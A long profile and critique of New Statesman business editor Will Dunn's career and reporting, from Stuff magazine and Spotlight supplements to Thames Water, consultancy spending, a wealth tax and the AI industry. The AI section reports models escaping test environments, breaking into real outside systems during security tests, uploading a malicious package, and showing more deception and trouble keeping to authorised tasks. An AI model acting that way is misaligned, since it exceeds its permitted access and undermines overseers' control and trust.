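# Will Dunn, business editor of the New Statesman: career and reporting

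## From editing Stuff to running the New Statesman's policy supplements

Will Dunn is a British journalist and the business editor of the New Statesman, a magazine of politics and culture. His staff page lists the cost of living, housing, employment, inflation and the Bank of England among his subjects. He has also written articles about the artificial intelligence industry and the British government's use of its products. Most of that reporting concerns large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of it. Before moving into business journalism, Dunn edited Stuff, a monthly consumer technology magazine. He then ran the New Statesman's policy supplements, which appear under the name Spotlight.

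Sidney and Beatrice Webb, two leading Fabians (socialists who favoured gradual reform over revolution), founded the New Statesman in April 1913 as a weekly review of politics and literature. George Bernard Shaw and H G Wells backed them. The economist John Maynard Keynes became chairman in 1931, and contributors included George Orwell and Virginia Woolf. On its history page, the New Statesman calls itself Britain's "leading progressive political and cultural magazine". The businessman Mike Danson bought it in 2008-09, and its parent company, Progressive Media Investments, also publishes Press Gazette, the trade title for journalists. Jason Cowley was editor from 2008 to 2024, a period that includes all of Dunn's work on the supplements. Tom McTague has been editor since 2025.

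### Stuff

Stuff has been published since 1998. In the blurb for its January 2016 issue, in Readly's *Stuff Magazine* (2016), the magazine promises everything from new apps to electric supercars, but describes its "heartland" as hardware: smartphones, tablets, televisions, cameras and other connected devices. Its publisher, Haymarket, had tried to broaden that focus a few years earlier. Macleod (2013), in *Haymarket relaunches Stuff with focus on apps and digital*, reported a redesign with a slightly smaller page and more room for software, which the editor, Will Findlater, explained to her.

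Two men called Will, Findlater and Dunn, edited Stuff within about three years, and it is easy to credit one with the other's work. Findlater was still editor in May 2013, so Dunn's editorship began later. Stuff also had a separate post of global editor-in-chief. Findlater held it until he left for the cycling site Bike Radar and Guy Cocker replaced him, according to FIPP's *Stuff announces new global editor-in-chief*, an undated notice from the magazine industry's trade body. Dunn's title was "editor". An undated Stuff listing shows two of his features, on graphene and on smart glasses, beside news of the Amazon Fire Phone's arrival in Britain, so he was writing for the magazine by about autumn 2014.

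The fullest account of how he ran the magazine comes from a briefing he gave to Gorkana, a media-information firm that connects editors with public relations people seeking coverage for their clients. Gorkana's write-up, *Stuff*, puts the circulation at more than 57,000 and adds that the magazine claimed a digital reach of some three million users worldwide through its website, stuff.tv. A shorter Gorkana notice specifies that the 57,000 are monthly print copies and dates the briefing to 18 February, without giving a year.

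The Stuff briefing almost certainly took place in 2016. Gorkana's events archive lists it a few places away from a briefing with the news site Quartz on 5 April 2016, and another Gorkana listing has it next to an article on virtual reality as a technology trend for 2016. February 2017 is too late, because Dunn was working on New Statesman supplements by September 2016.

Dunn talked to the publicists mostly about voice. "I don't write for a particular reader, I write for tone," he said. With the bylines removed, a magazine or website ought to look like the work of one person, a "style entity" in his phrase. This was an unusual thing to tell publicists, whose work is built on target audiences, and one of them, Beth Mitchell of Red Consultancy, picked it out as the most interesting idea of the morning. Dunn had a commercial reason for his approach. Newspapers and national media were covering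 technology more and more, so Stuff could not count on having a story to itself. It had to stand out by telling the story differently, usually by finding a slightly odd or funny point, and by leaving out the parts that did not matter.

The other principle was to prefer "things to know" to "things to buy". One of his favourite features was about a company that made 3D-printed bionic arms, which few Stuff readers would be looking to buy. He liked the story and the way the arms looked. Dunn admitted that the magazine dropped items just because the images had not arrived. He asked publicists to email, to wait a day before chasing, and to describe a product briefly instead of pitching a ready-made feature such as a list of "Mother's Day tech ideas". Mitchell got the impression that Dunn thought journalists and publicists depended on each other.

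Guy Cocker described Stuff differently to Gorkana, apparently about a year later, since he mentioned Samsung's recent report on its Note 7 batteries. He said the magazine existed to pick out the best products for people "to lust after, buy and use", and contrasted it with outlets that covered industry news or technology nobody could yet afford. Dunn's emphasis on knowing over buying was therefore a choice. But the difference between the two men may be smaller than it sounds, because both were talking to publicists and the January 2016 issue, which probably came out under Dunn, still centred on hardware.

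His own writing for Stuff gives some idea of the tone he meant. In *How graphene gadgets will take us back in time*, an undated column, Dunn argues that graphene, a form of carbon with unusual physical properties, will make future gadgets resemble old ones. He leads into this serious subject with a humorous description of life before plastic: "Products were made from wood and metal and bits of whale."

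### Spotlight

Dunn moved to the New Statesman in 2016, and its supplements narrow the date. The New Statesman (2016) credited only one editor, Guy Clapperton, in a cyber security supplement published on 26 February. The New Statesman's *Cyber Security* (2016), a second supplement that went to press in September, credits Dunn, Clapperton and Zoe Grunewald. (Its small print gives a publication date in May 2016, apparently left over from an earlier issue, since the articles discuss the Brexit vote and the Rio Olympics.) Ten months later, the New Statesman's *Emerging Technologies* (2017) lists Dunn as special projects editor.

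According to a New Statesman staff biography, Dunn edited the regular Spotlight supplements, each on a single area of policy, "from housing and energy to cyber security", as well as other supplements and sponsored publications. Spotlight came with the weekly magazine and was free to download. A typical issue contained interviews with politicians and executives, columns by MPs, short news items and features by a small staff.

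Companies helped to pay for the supplement, and their contributions appeared among the journalism. The September 2016 issue has two articles by the head of Avatu, an information security firm. One explains new European data protection rules and ends with a telephone number for readers who need help complying. The other draws lessons for company security from Britain's Olympic team. Both are labelled "Advertorial", meaning an advertisement in the form of an article, as is a piece by the technology company Unisys in favour of common standards for biometric identification. In July 2017 the law firm Bond Dickinson used the supplement to recommend partnerships between large and small companies, a kind of deal on which law firms advise. The supplement's own articles, written by its staff or invited outsiders, have no such label. Unlike the supplement, the weekly magazine also earns money from subscriptions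 and newsstand sales. The credits page of the New Statesman's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists three editorial staff, Dunn and two writers, and six commercial staff.

The British Society of Magazine Editors (BSME), which gives annual awards to editors and columnists, named Spotlight its Launch of the Year in November 2017. InPublishing's *BSME Awards 2017* (2017) lists the award under Dunn's name, with Progressive Digital Media as the publisher. The day after the ceremony, the New Statesman (2017) described Spotlight as "specialist business content" and reported that the judges had called the supplements a "great example of monetising a brand without losing its integrity", which is partly praise for the business model. Cowley won the current affairs and politics award at the same ceremony.

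The 2019 supplement on AI offered better evidence of integrity. Oscar Williams, working for Spotlight and its sister site NS Tech, spent two months investigating how much the technology industry paid for British research into the ethics of AI. He used freedom of information requests to find that Oxford University had received at least £17m from Google over five years, much of it for technical work. Some of the industry's money had gone to the Oxford Internet Institute for research on how to make automated decisions explainable, and Williams identified two papers on the subject that did not acknowledge funding from DeepMind, Google's sister company. The institute replied that outside money did not compromise its research, and that the same academics had recently written papers critical of the industry. Williams did the reporting, but Dunn was the editor in charge, and technology supplements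 depend on technology companies for much of their advertising.

### Dunn's own articles for the supplements

Dunn's earliest known New Statesman article is an interview in the September 2016 supplement with Chi Onwurah, then Labour's shadow minister for culture and the digital economy. Onwurah had been a telecoms engineer before entering Parliament, and Dunn opens by noting how rare that is. She complained that the government boasted of putting more than £600m into cyber security when nearly all of it had gone to the intelligence services and critical national infrastructure, leaving little for the police or the country's 5.4 million small businesses.

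A member of Onwurah's staff had visited a legitimate website, where an advertisement installed malicious software. It spread to the office's servers over about three days, locked the files and demanded a ransom. Onwurah lost only a couple of days' work because she had a large support department. A small firm might have been out of action for much longer, and the disruption could have spread to the large firms it supplied. Dunn asked who was there to help small firms. Onwurah pointed to Cyber Essentials, a government accreditation scheme that just over 2,100 businesses had joined. She wanted insurers to give discounts to firms that trained their staff, and she wanted the state to help small businesses with cyber security as the fire brigade helps them with their alarms.

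The article gives the take-up rate represented by those 2,100 businesses as 0.0004 per cent. The correct figure is about 0.04 per cent, a hundred times higher. Her point still easily holds, but the article includes no minister's response to it.

His July 2017 article on Improbable, a London startup that had just raised $502m, is more ambitious. Dunn called most of the press's description of Improbable as a virtual reality company "simplistic and misleading", and explained what its product did. SpatialOS was a kind of operating system that ran across thousands of computers, whereas Windows runs on one. Game developers could use it to build a single world for very large numbers of players, in which everything a player did had lasting effects. He compared this with the biggest event in online gaming up to then, a 2014 battle in Eve Online, when the game had to run at a tenth of its normal speed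 because more than 2,500 players were on one map.

Dunn also wrote that such simulations could be the "most disruptive technology in government since the ballot box". Herman Narula, one of Improbable's founders, told him that the company had modelled Cambridge, including its transport, utilities and phone networks and the spread of panic among its people. In the model, switching off communications limited the damage in some emergencies, because panic spread less and fewer people took to the roads. Narula offered this as an example of a result that nobody would guess, not as a policy proposal.

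Dunn was impressed, and he took Narula's word for the Cambridge result, with no outside expert to assess it. He was more doubtful about the politics. He wrote that the founders assumed people listen to reason, whereas forecasts of the economic harm from Brexit had only fed the Leave campaign's rhetoric against experts. He thought businesses were more likely to use simulations to argue for the policies they wanted than governments were to learn from them. He also asked the founders whether they had thought about the power a successful platform would give them, a question Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had been slow to consider.

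Dunn's signed contributions to the June 2019 supplement, on AI, were two news items. In the first, he reported that 42 countries had adopted AI principles drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. He noted that the principles had no legal force but that earlier OECD principles had been written into law. In the second, he reported that David Cameron, the former prime minister, had become chairman of the advisory board of Afiniti, an American company that used AI to gather information about people as they spoke to call centres. He also listed the other advisory posts Cameron had taken since leaving office.

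Two unsigned editorials from his time in charge deal with machines whose behaviour is hard to explain. The first, from July 2017, describes a 1990s experiment in which Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, let a computer evolve the code for a microchip by keeping the most effective random pieces and recombining them. After a few thousand generations the chip could tell two sounds apart, and Thompson needed some time to work out how. The second, New Statesman's *The danger of the Black Box* (2019), starts from E M Forster's story *The Machine Stops* and warns that engineers already could not say why a self-driving car had acted as it did. Editors often write such pieces themselves, but the online version is bylined only "Spotlight", so Dunn's authorship is a guess.

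### The move from gadgets to policy

Dunn does not seem to have explained in public why he left a consumer magazine for policy supplements. The most likely link is technology. A former editor of Stuff could write about cyber security at once, and the subject also involved public spending, regulation and company risk. The Improbable article similarly moves within a few pages from a video game to the planning of roads and hospitals. Spotlight also covered housing and energy, which are much closer to what he writes about now than to gadgets. This explanation is an inference from the published work, and he may simply have taken a good job when it came up.

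His New Statesman biographies don't mention Stuff either, so the link between the two halves of his career rests on the dates and the shared subject. Because his name is common, that link should be treated with some care, though the staff page does at least link to his social media account, @willydunn. There is no public record of what he did before Stuff, the month he became its editor, or exactly when he left. It is also unclear when he stopped running the supplements. He was still special projects editor in June 2019, but Oscar Williams held the post by November 2021, when the New Statesman published *Cyber Security* (2021). His staff page gives his present title, business editor, but not the date he took it up.

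## The business editor's job and his reporting on the British economy

Dunn already had the title of business editor when the New Statesman launched the section he was to run, probably in late 2020. That date is only an inference, because the announcement in InPublishing is undated. One of the section's first articles advised Brexit negotiators to think about theatres instead of fishing boats, which suggests that the launch came before Britain and the European Union agreed their trade deal on 24 December 2020. The publishers also said that Covid-19 had changed world trade, so the pandemic was already under way.

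The section would cover companies, finance, sustainability and the world of work. David Tomchak, the magazine's head of digital, promised "the very best-in-class data journalism" and said the magazine's business readers wanted in-depth reporting on the people who make decisions in companies. Some of the reporting would come from four new specialist titles from the same publisher: Investment Monitor, Energy Monitor, Tech Monitor and City Monitor. The section opened with an analysis of every company officer in the UK, which found that women would have to wait 30 years for equal representation in boardrooms. Other data articles covered Chinese takeovers of British companies and the moral and financial complications of investing in Saudi Arabia.

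Tomchak described a section for people in business, but Dunn's articles since then have more often been about how much the public pays and what it pays for.

Dunn's staff page at the New Statesman listed the same economic subjects, from housing to the Bank of England's interest-rate setters, in April 2024, June 2026 and late November 2026, when he was still business editor. Over the same period, the recent articles that the magazine listed shifted towards politics. Most of the nine listed in April 2024 were economic, including one about rising prices and one about a man who thought he had been paying his tax until the tax authority, HMRC, billed him for £300,000. Of the nine listed in June 2026, five were about party politics and one was about an AI festival. The other three covered government borrowing costs, bond investors' opinion of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and pension funds'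 exposure to SpaceX. The November list was also mostly political. These are small samples, and Starmer's fall in June would have drawn any political magazine's writers towards Westminster. Still, the subjects on the staff page give no indication that Dunn writes about politics or AI.

### Thames Water

In March 2024 the shareholders of Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, withdrew from a plan to invest another £500m. Dunn's *Who killed Thames Water?* (2024) treats the company's likely insolvency as a murder mystery with four suspects: Sajid Javid, Australian investment managers, the weather and Margaret Thatcher.

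The surprising one is Javid, who as chancellor in 2019 rejected official advice to stop using the retail price index (RPI), an old measure of inflation that runs too high, and put the matter off until 2030. About £9.5bn of Thames's £16.5bn debt (57.6 per cent) grew with RPI, but the company could raise its bills only in line with CPIH, a newer and lower measure. Dunn gives the two rates as 4.5 and 3.8 per cent. That gap would cost Thames some £67m a year. It would have cost more in 2022, when RPI peaked at 14 per cent, but it can explain just a small part of the company's trouble, and Dunn says only that it "helps tip the scales".

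His main case is against Macquarie, the Australian firm that bought Thames in 2006 for £8bn. Macquarie used a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows much of the price and the acquired company takes on the debt. Thames's debt rose from £3.4bn to £10.8bn by the time Macquarie sold up in 2017. David Black, chief executive of the regulator, Ofwat, told Dunn that water companies "have increased their debt levels to pay dividends". Richard Murphy, an accounting professor at Sheffield University, examined 20 years of balance sheets from the nine big water and sewage companies and concluded that shareholders, taken together, had provided no net capital. Dunn says little about the years after Macquarie left, though by his own figures Thames took on a further £5.7bn in that time, more than a third of its total debt.

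Dunn argues that Thatcher's government restricted borrowing by the regional water boards after 1979 until private money looked like the only way to pay for repairs. He makes the same complaint about her housing policy, saying that selling council houses could have worked if councils had been free to borrow and build replacements. Murphy adds that the state can always borrow more cheaply than a company.

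The former Conservative minister John Redwood makes the best case for the other side in *Thames Water. Paying for bigger sewers*. He points out that nationalised water companies also put sewage into rivers and the sea, and that they spent too little on pipes because the cost fell on taxpayers. Governments of both main parties put other demands for public money ahead of water, whereas the privatised companies could raise capital and did spend more. Murphy's point about cheap borrowing does not answer this, because a low interest rate does not help a water board if the Treasury will not let it borrow. Redwood's history suggests that the Treasury was already reluctant before Thatcher came to power.

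Eight days after Dunn's article, Thames's parent company, Kemble Water, announced that it had defaulted on its debt. The New Statesman (2024) reported that the shareholders had wanted a 40 per cent rise in bills, lower fines for environmental breaches and continued dividends, and had refused to pay when Ofwat said no. The economist Dieter Helm, in *Performance politics and the Thames Water scandal*, complains that politicians have blamed the company's executives, then the regulator, then the previous government, and have used this to put off deciding what to do. The possible causes Dunn lists include an inflation index and the rain, which are less convenient to blame, but he doesn't propose a remedy either.

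### Waste and consultants

Three weeks later Dunn published *Labour's waste-finder general* (2024), an interview with Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who then chaired the Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group that examines government spending. It opens with the Palace of Westminster, which could cost £22bn and take 76 years to refurbish because successive parliaments have avoided the job. Dunn sees the same neglect of maintenance in water, railways, hospitals and schools. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, had put the resulting waste at £20bn a year.

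Hillier's explanation was "cost shunting", or taking money from one budget to meet an emergency in another. She blamed bad contracts on "incompetence, rather than wilful profiteering". She wanted "slow politics", with policy made at least 20 years ahead. The interview is admiring, but Dunn's one real objection is good. He argues that George Osborne, the former chancellor, could have called the HS2 railway slow politics, and that politicians are tempted to cancel such long projects to pay for something quicker.

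Labour set up an Office for Value for Money to question spending before it happened. It closed after a year, having cost £1.6m. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) have since given a reason to doubt the idea. They too found that public bodies shift costs on to one another, but also that the Treasury already controls the planning and approval of spending too tightly, while control is weak later, when services spend the money.

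In *Has the bonfire of consultants begun?* (2025), Dunn checked Labour's promise to halve spending on management consultants and save £750m a year against the contracts the government had awarded. Using data from Tussell, a company that tracks public contracts, he counted 1,979 consultancy awards worth £2.17bn between July 2024, when Labour took office, and the middle of January. The Conservatives had awarded £1.29bn in the same months a year earlier.

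A single award accounts for much of the increase. HMRC gave Fujitsu £509.6m to help businesses with the paperwork for trade with Northern Ireland after Brexit. Without it, the total would still have been almost 30 per cent higher than the year before. Dunn concedes that officials had tendered or agreed many of the contracts before the election, so the figures are weak evidence of whether Labour was keeping its promise. The Fujitsu award helps explain why such promises are hard to keep. It extended a contract from 2020, and moving the work to another company would have been expensive and disruptive, a problem known as vendor lock-in. Dunn writes that "any sensible private company" will make its services easier to start using than to stop.

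The National Audit Office is less critical of consultants than Dunn is. Ten months after his article, it published *Lessons learned* (2025), a report on how government departments use them. In a notice entitled *Government lacks a clear picture on how much it spends on consultants*, the office said that 86 per cent of survey respondents had found consultants' contributions valuable, and that consultants could supply expertise for which demand was unpredictable. It agreed with Dunn that they should not replace skills the civil service ought to have. It also found that the government has no consistent figures for departments' spending on consultants, which will make it hard to tell whether Labour has halved that spending.

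Dunn returned to the subject, with more jokes, in *Abandon all hope ye who examine government spending* (August 2026), for which he searched Contracts Finder, the government's public database, and similar sites. Birmingham City Council, which had lost well over £1bn by underpaying women, had awarded up to £1.59m to consultants for advice on equal pay. Sport England had spent £105,000 on a "brand narrative". The Northern Lighthouse Board had paid £78,000 for advice on handling the media after a serious incident. Dunn keeps asking "Shouldn't this just be someone's job?" and concludes that much of the money goes to the management and owners of private companies, leaving less for services.

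The contracts for which Dunn gives a price total roughly £22m, about 0.005 per cent of the £461bn he says is spent each year on procurement from the private sector. He includes them because they are absurd, and they cannot show how much of the rest is wasted. One contract, worth £10.5m, to transport four pupils with special educational needs, makes up nearly half of the £22m. Dunn does not say how many years it covers or what the journeys involve. He says the wages and equipment "obviously" cost far less than the award, but gives no breakdown.

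A reader who had spent decades doing contract work from a university research institute objected in the comments under Dunn's column that a council may need a specialist for only one small project, and may have nothing for that person to do afterwards if it hires them permanently. This argument supports the use of equal pay consultants, but not a £1.83m contract to clean one school for three years, because the school will still need cleaning after the contract ends.

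### A tax on large fortunes

The French economist Gabriel Zucman wants a 2 per cent annual tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than €100m. Other taxes they pay would count towards the 2 per cent, and countries would try to collect the tax even from people who moved abroad. He estimates that a British version, starting at £100m, would raise £10bn a year. In *Gabriel Zucman* (2026), Dunn sympathises with the aim and spends much of the interview testing how the tax would work.

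Dunn first asked whether the fortunes on Zucman's graphs were real or the product of inflated share prices. Zucman replied that Elon Musk had found $44bn to buy Twitter when he wanted it. Dunn then brought up the tax gap, the £59.2bn that the Treasury is owed each year but does not receive. He asked why the government should start with the wealthy, when small businesses account for 60 per cent of the gap and wealthy individuals for 5 per cent. Zucman said the government should pursue both, but that 1,000 very rich people are easier to find than traders who take cash.

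Dunn's best question to Zucman used the example of a company that has a market value of £300m and makes £10m a year in profit. Its founder owns half, so she is worth £150m and her share of the profit is £5m. A 2 per cent tax on her wealth would take £3m, equivalent to a 60 per cent income tax. Zucman thought that was acceptable, because very rich people earn about 6 per cent on their wealth on average. At that rate, someone with £1bn would have an income of £60m and pay £20m, or one third of it.

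Both calculations are right, and they differ only in the rate of return. A 2 per cent tax on wealth takes a third of the income if the wealth earns 6 per cent, 60 per cent if it earns 3.3 per cent, as the founder's does, and all of it if it earns 2 per cent. A founder whose company makes no profit would have to sell shares to pay. But Dunn's example sounds harsher than it is, because the founder's existing taxes count towards the £3m. If she took her profit as dividends, she would already owe nearly £2m at Britain's top rate, and Zucman's tax would add about £1m.

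Companies that investors value highly before they make a profit are a harder case. Amazon was worth more than $10bn in 1998 but made no profit until 2003, so Jeff Bezos would have had to sell a large part of his stake to pay the tax as the company grew. Dunn thought such forced sales would push down share prices and people's pensions. Zucman said a different ownership structure would make "zero difference" to what such companies were worth. Neither offered evidence on this point, which an economist who opposed the tax would press hardest.

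Dunn was also sceptical about Zucman's explanation for the tax's defeat in France, where legislators rejected it in October 2025 even though one poll found 86 per cent support. Zucman blamed newspapers owned by billionaires and said journalists had told him of articles that never ran. Dunn thought this sounded a little like Donald Trump on the "fake-news media", and asked whether people might simply disagree with Zucman.

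### Columns and sketches

Dunn also writes political sketches, which are short, satirical eyewitness reports. British newspapers have long published them, and the New Statesman has a section for them. Dunn's *At Labour conference, the main character was Farage* (2025) begins outside the hall in Liverpool, where two protesters are struggling into a white elephant costume with "Carbon Capture and Storage" written on its side. *Thank you, Keir Starmer, next* (2026), published the day Starmer resigned, makes fun of how routine the fall of a prime minister has become.

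The section also includes columns without eyewitness reporting, such as the one on government contracts. In another, from July 2026, Dunn called on Britain to unite behind Count Binface, a joke candidate, in Nigel Farage's by-election at Clacton. According to the summary in *Will Dunn*, a press directory profile, he argued that "fool" candidates help a democracy by exposing the pretensions of powerful people.

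The BSME named him consumer Columnist of the Year in 2025, eight years after its award for Spotlight. The list of winners in InPublishing's *BSME Awards 2025* (2025) does not give the judges' reasons or identify the columns he entered.

His sketch of that autumn's Budget, *Rachel Reeves' rage-bait Budget* (2025), makes a serious argument. Reeves, the chancellor, had prepared the public for a rise in income tax, then dropped the idea. After the Budget, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts, revealed that higher tax receipts had more than offset its downgrade to the productivity forecast, and that she had known this since 17 September. Opponents accused her of lying to justify £26bn of tax rises. Dunn imagines a two-year-old with a rattle questioning Starmer about the OBR's "pre-measures forecast" during a nursery visit.

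Dunn then defends Reeves. With schools full of asbestos and prisons releasing convicts early to save money, he argues, nobody could believe that the government had been too gloomy about its finances. He thinks the real dishonesty lay in stealth taxes that push ten million people into new tax brackets and in efficiency savings that will be very hard to achieve. His list of failing services is good evidence that money was short, but Reeves's critics were asking a narrower question, whether she should have told the public in early November that the forecasts were better than she had made them sound. Dunn answers that the Budget choices were hers to make and that she "did not owe the BBC a full explanation on every point".

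## Reporting on the AI industry: its claims, its money and its data

The ideas behind most of Dunn's articles on the AI industry already appear in his October 2023 review of *The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had since started another AI company, Inflection. Suleyman warned that AI and cheap gene synthesis could soon give any terrorist group or cult the power to kill on a vast scale. In the review, *Trapped in the AI echo chamber*, Dunn (2023) took the warning seriously but was more interested in whether the people giving it believed it and what they stood to gain.

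### Chatbots as an echo

The review starts with Julia Donaldson's children's book *The Highway Rat*, in which a duck escapes a greedy rat by leading him to a cave. The rat shouts his demands for cake, takes the echo for another voice agreeing with him, walks in and is lost. Dunn thinks ChatGPT has the same effect on its users. Following Suleyman's explanation, he says the software splits text into tokens (short groups of letters or symbols) and learns from trillions of sentences how each token relates to the others. Given a prompt, it calculates which sequence of tokens people are most likely to accept as a good answer.

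Dunn also draws on the philosophers of language Gottlob Frege and Saul Kripke, who tried to explain what connects a word to the thing it stands for. Dunn argues that ChatGPT has no such connection, because it processes "pencil" only as a set of letters likely to appear near "paper". Depending on the prompt, it will generate a claim that it is sentient or a denial.

This short account is fair, but it merges two stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next token in existing text, whether or not people would like the result. Developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly, and its tendency to tell users what they want to hear comes mostly from this second stage. Since 2023, developers have also trained models heavily on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer and a wrong one is not rewarded, even if it is convincing.

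The comparison to an echo implies that a model cannot produce anything new, and by November 2026 that had proved wrong. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof weakens Dunn's doubts about what such a system could do, but not his point about reference, because a proof cannot show that a model's words connect to the world or that the model experiences anything.

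Dunn also objected on moral grounds. Suleyman wrote that AI could "ace" the exams that doctors and lawyers sit. Dunn replied that passing an exam might only require producing acceptable tokens, while being a doctor takes a human mind that evolved to cope with real life. Many people in AI prefer to say that humans, too, just receive inputs and generate outputs. Dunn attributed this belief to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and called it "a dehumanising view, corrosive to conventional ethics".

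He came back to it in July 2025, after an evening in a London bookshop where a tarot reader and a DeepMind scientist discussed divination. Dunn's *Magic and divination in the age of AI* (2025) retells John Searle's thought experiment of the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to arrange Chinese symbols into replies, and people outside the room think the person speaks the language. Dunn writes that the companies say their models reason, while scientists and philosophers of language disagree. Philosophers also disagree with one another, and Dunn leaves out the best-known reply to Searle, which is that the whole system of person and rule book might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't.

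His main evidence for Altman's opinion is a tweet from late 2022, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The phrase describes a program that strings words together convincingly but at random. From this he concludes that Silicon Valley has convinced itself that it can treat people as it likes. One joking tweet is weak evidence for that, and the conclusion doesn't follow anyway, because someone can think the brain is a kind of machine and still think it wrong to hurt or rob people. The bookshop sketch is more persuasive about trust. Dunn cites a survey that found therapy to be the most popular use of chatbots, and compares chatbots to oracles whose priorities nobody outside the companies that make them can inspect. Dunn (2026) later extended this worry to Whitehall in *The silent coup*.

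### Warnings that attract investors

In the 2023 review, Dunn asks whether AI executives are rats or ducks, meaning whether they believe the echo or only use it. His example is Lilian Weng, an OpenAI executive who had tweeted that talking to ChatGPT made her feel "heard & warm". He points out that she knew how the software worked and posted the tweet a day after OpenAI announced its new voice features.

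He then makes the same argument about catastrophe. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that his industry could do "significant harm to the world" unless governments worked with it. Dunn accepts that the fear may be genuine, but he argues that investors like power, even destructive power. The value of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, rose by $34bn on the day of the hearing. He also argues that if the companies are the only ones who can solve the crisis they describe, they get to set the terms of their own regulation.

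The share price is poor evidence. Microsoft was worth more than $2trn, so $34bn was a rise of about 1.5 per cent, a normal move for one day, and Dunn does not show that the hearing caused it. The point about regulation is stronger, and others have since made it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors also concentrates power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies. Dunn found Suleyman's two big risks convincing and wrote that lawmakers should listen but ask whether the warnings had more than one purpose.

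By April 2026 Dunn was less patient. Anthropic had said it would not release Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Dunn's *Mythos and the insecurity avalanche* (2026) opens by parodying the sales pitch, presenting the product as a demon about to escape its cage: "subscribe and perhaps it will spare you". He traced this way of selling AI to 2019, when OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release and then released it.

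The rest of the article is much more careful than the opening. Britain's AI Security Institute had found Mythos "a step up" on earlier models. Mythos was the first to complete a hacking test that would take an experienced human about 20 hours, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. Experts told Dunn to expect an "avalanche" of newly discovered flaws that companies were not prepared for. He attributes this to money, because fixing a flaw in a factory's controllers may mean shutting the factory, so many users wait a year or more, or never do it. Criminals have a financial incentive to act quickly. In 2022 a hacker who had broken into a network usually took eight hours or more to hand the access to a buyer, and by 2026 it took a little over 20 seconds. Dunn thought Anthropic might be nervous less because Mythos could break into any system than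 because so many systems were already insecure.

Opinion on Mythos was divided. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* took the alarm at face value, and noted that the model had escaped its test environment and posted online details of how it did so. The Observer's *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026) described the company's approach as "probably a bit of both" hype and responsibility. The chair of the Federal Reserve and the US treasury secretary were worried enough to call in the heads of the big American banks.

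Events that autumn made it harder to treat the warnings as marketing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Dunn had reassured readers in April that controlled tests were "quite different from the real world", but these tests had affected real systems.

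The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had reportedly shown more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks, which would make it harder to sell to businesses. Since a successor came out in November, the delay may not have cost OpenAI much, and a company can profit from looking careful. But a warning can be good for business and also true, as Dunn allowed in 2023. The 2026 parody leaves less room for that possibility. Some British journalists still firmly share the parody's view. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect that autumn, argued that the industry itself had imposed the story of AI destroying humanity.

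### The crash that did not start in July 2024

Dunn's *When the AI bubble bursts* (2024) begins with Charles Darwin, who in 1852 sold his shares in the London and North Western Railway "with groans & sighs". He and his wife had lost nearly £800 on them, or about £94,000 in today's money. Dunn sees the same pattern in radio shares in the 1920s and internet shares in the 1990s. People discover an opportunity, decide it is the future, and pay prices that depend on the story lasting. He cites a study that found a bubble in three out of four major innovations over two centuries. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* appears to describe the same study, which counted 37 bubbles among 51 innovations, and adds that most of the bubbles were not calamitous. Bubbles are also weak evidence of whether a technology works, since Darwin's railway company ran trains for another 70 years.

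The dot-com crash began on 10 March 2000, but a week later the New York Times was still reporting a surge in technology shares. Dunn suggested that people might remember 24 July 2024 in the same way. On that day the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, lost a trillion dollars as investors asked when AI would show up in earnings.

Dunn hedged the suggestion with a "may", but it was wrong. A year later he reported that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had reached a market value of $4trn, the highest in history. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8bn, nearly four times what it was in the summer of 2024.

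Nvidia's revenue is other companies' spending, and Dunn mainly asked whether those companies would ever earn it back. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, had calculated that they needed $600bn in revenue for each year of spending at the 2024 rate. Dunn compared this with the $513bn that the entire American oil and gas extraction industry turned over in 2022. Dunn doesn't explain Cahn's calculation. Cahn took the $150bn a year that Nvidia was about to earn from data centres and doubled it to cover buildings, energy and other equipment. He then doubled it again because the businesses that use the computing power need a profit margin.

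Nvidia now earns about $430bn a year from data centres, if its latest quarter is typical, and the same calculation puts the sales needed at roughly $1.7trn. Those sales need not come at once, because chips last several years, but if the spending continues they must eventually reach that level every year. JPMorgan Chase used a different method and estimated a lower figure of $650bn of AI revenue a year for companies to earn a 10 per cent return on the investment projected by 2030, according to The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession*.

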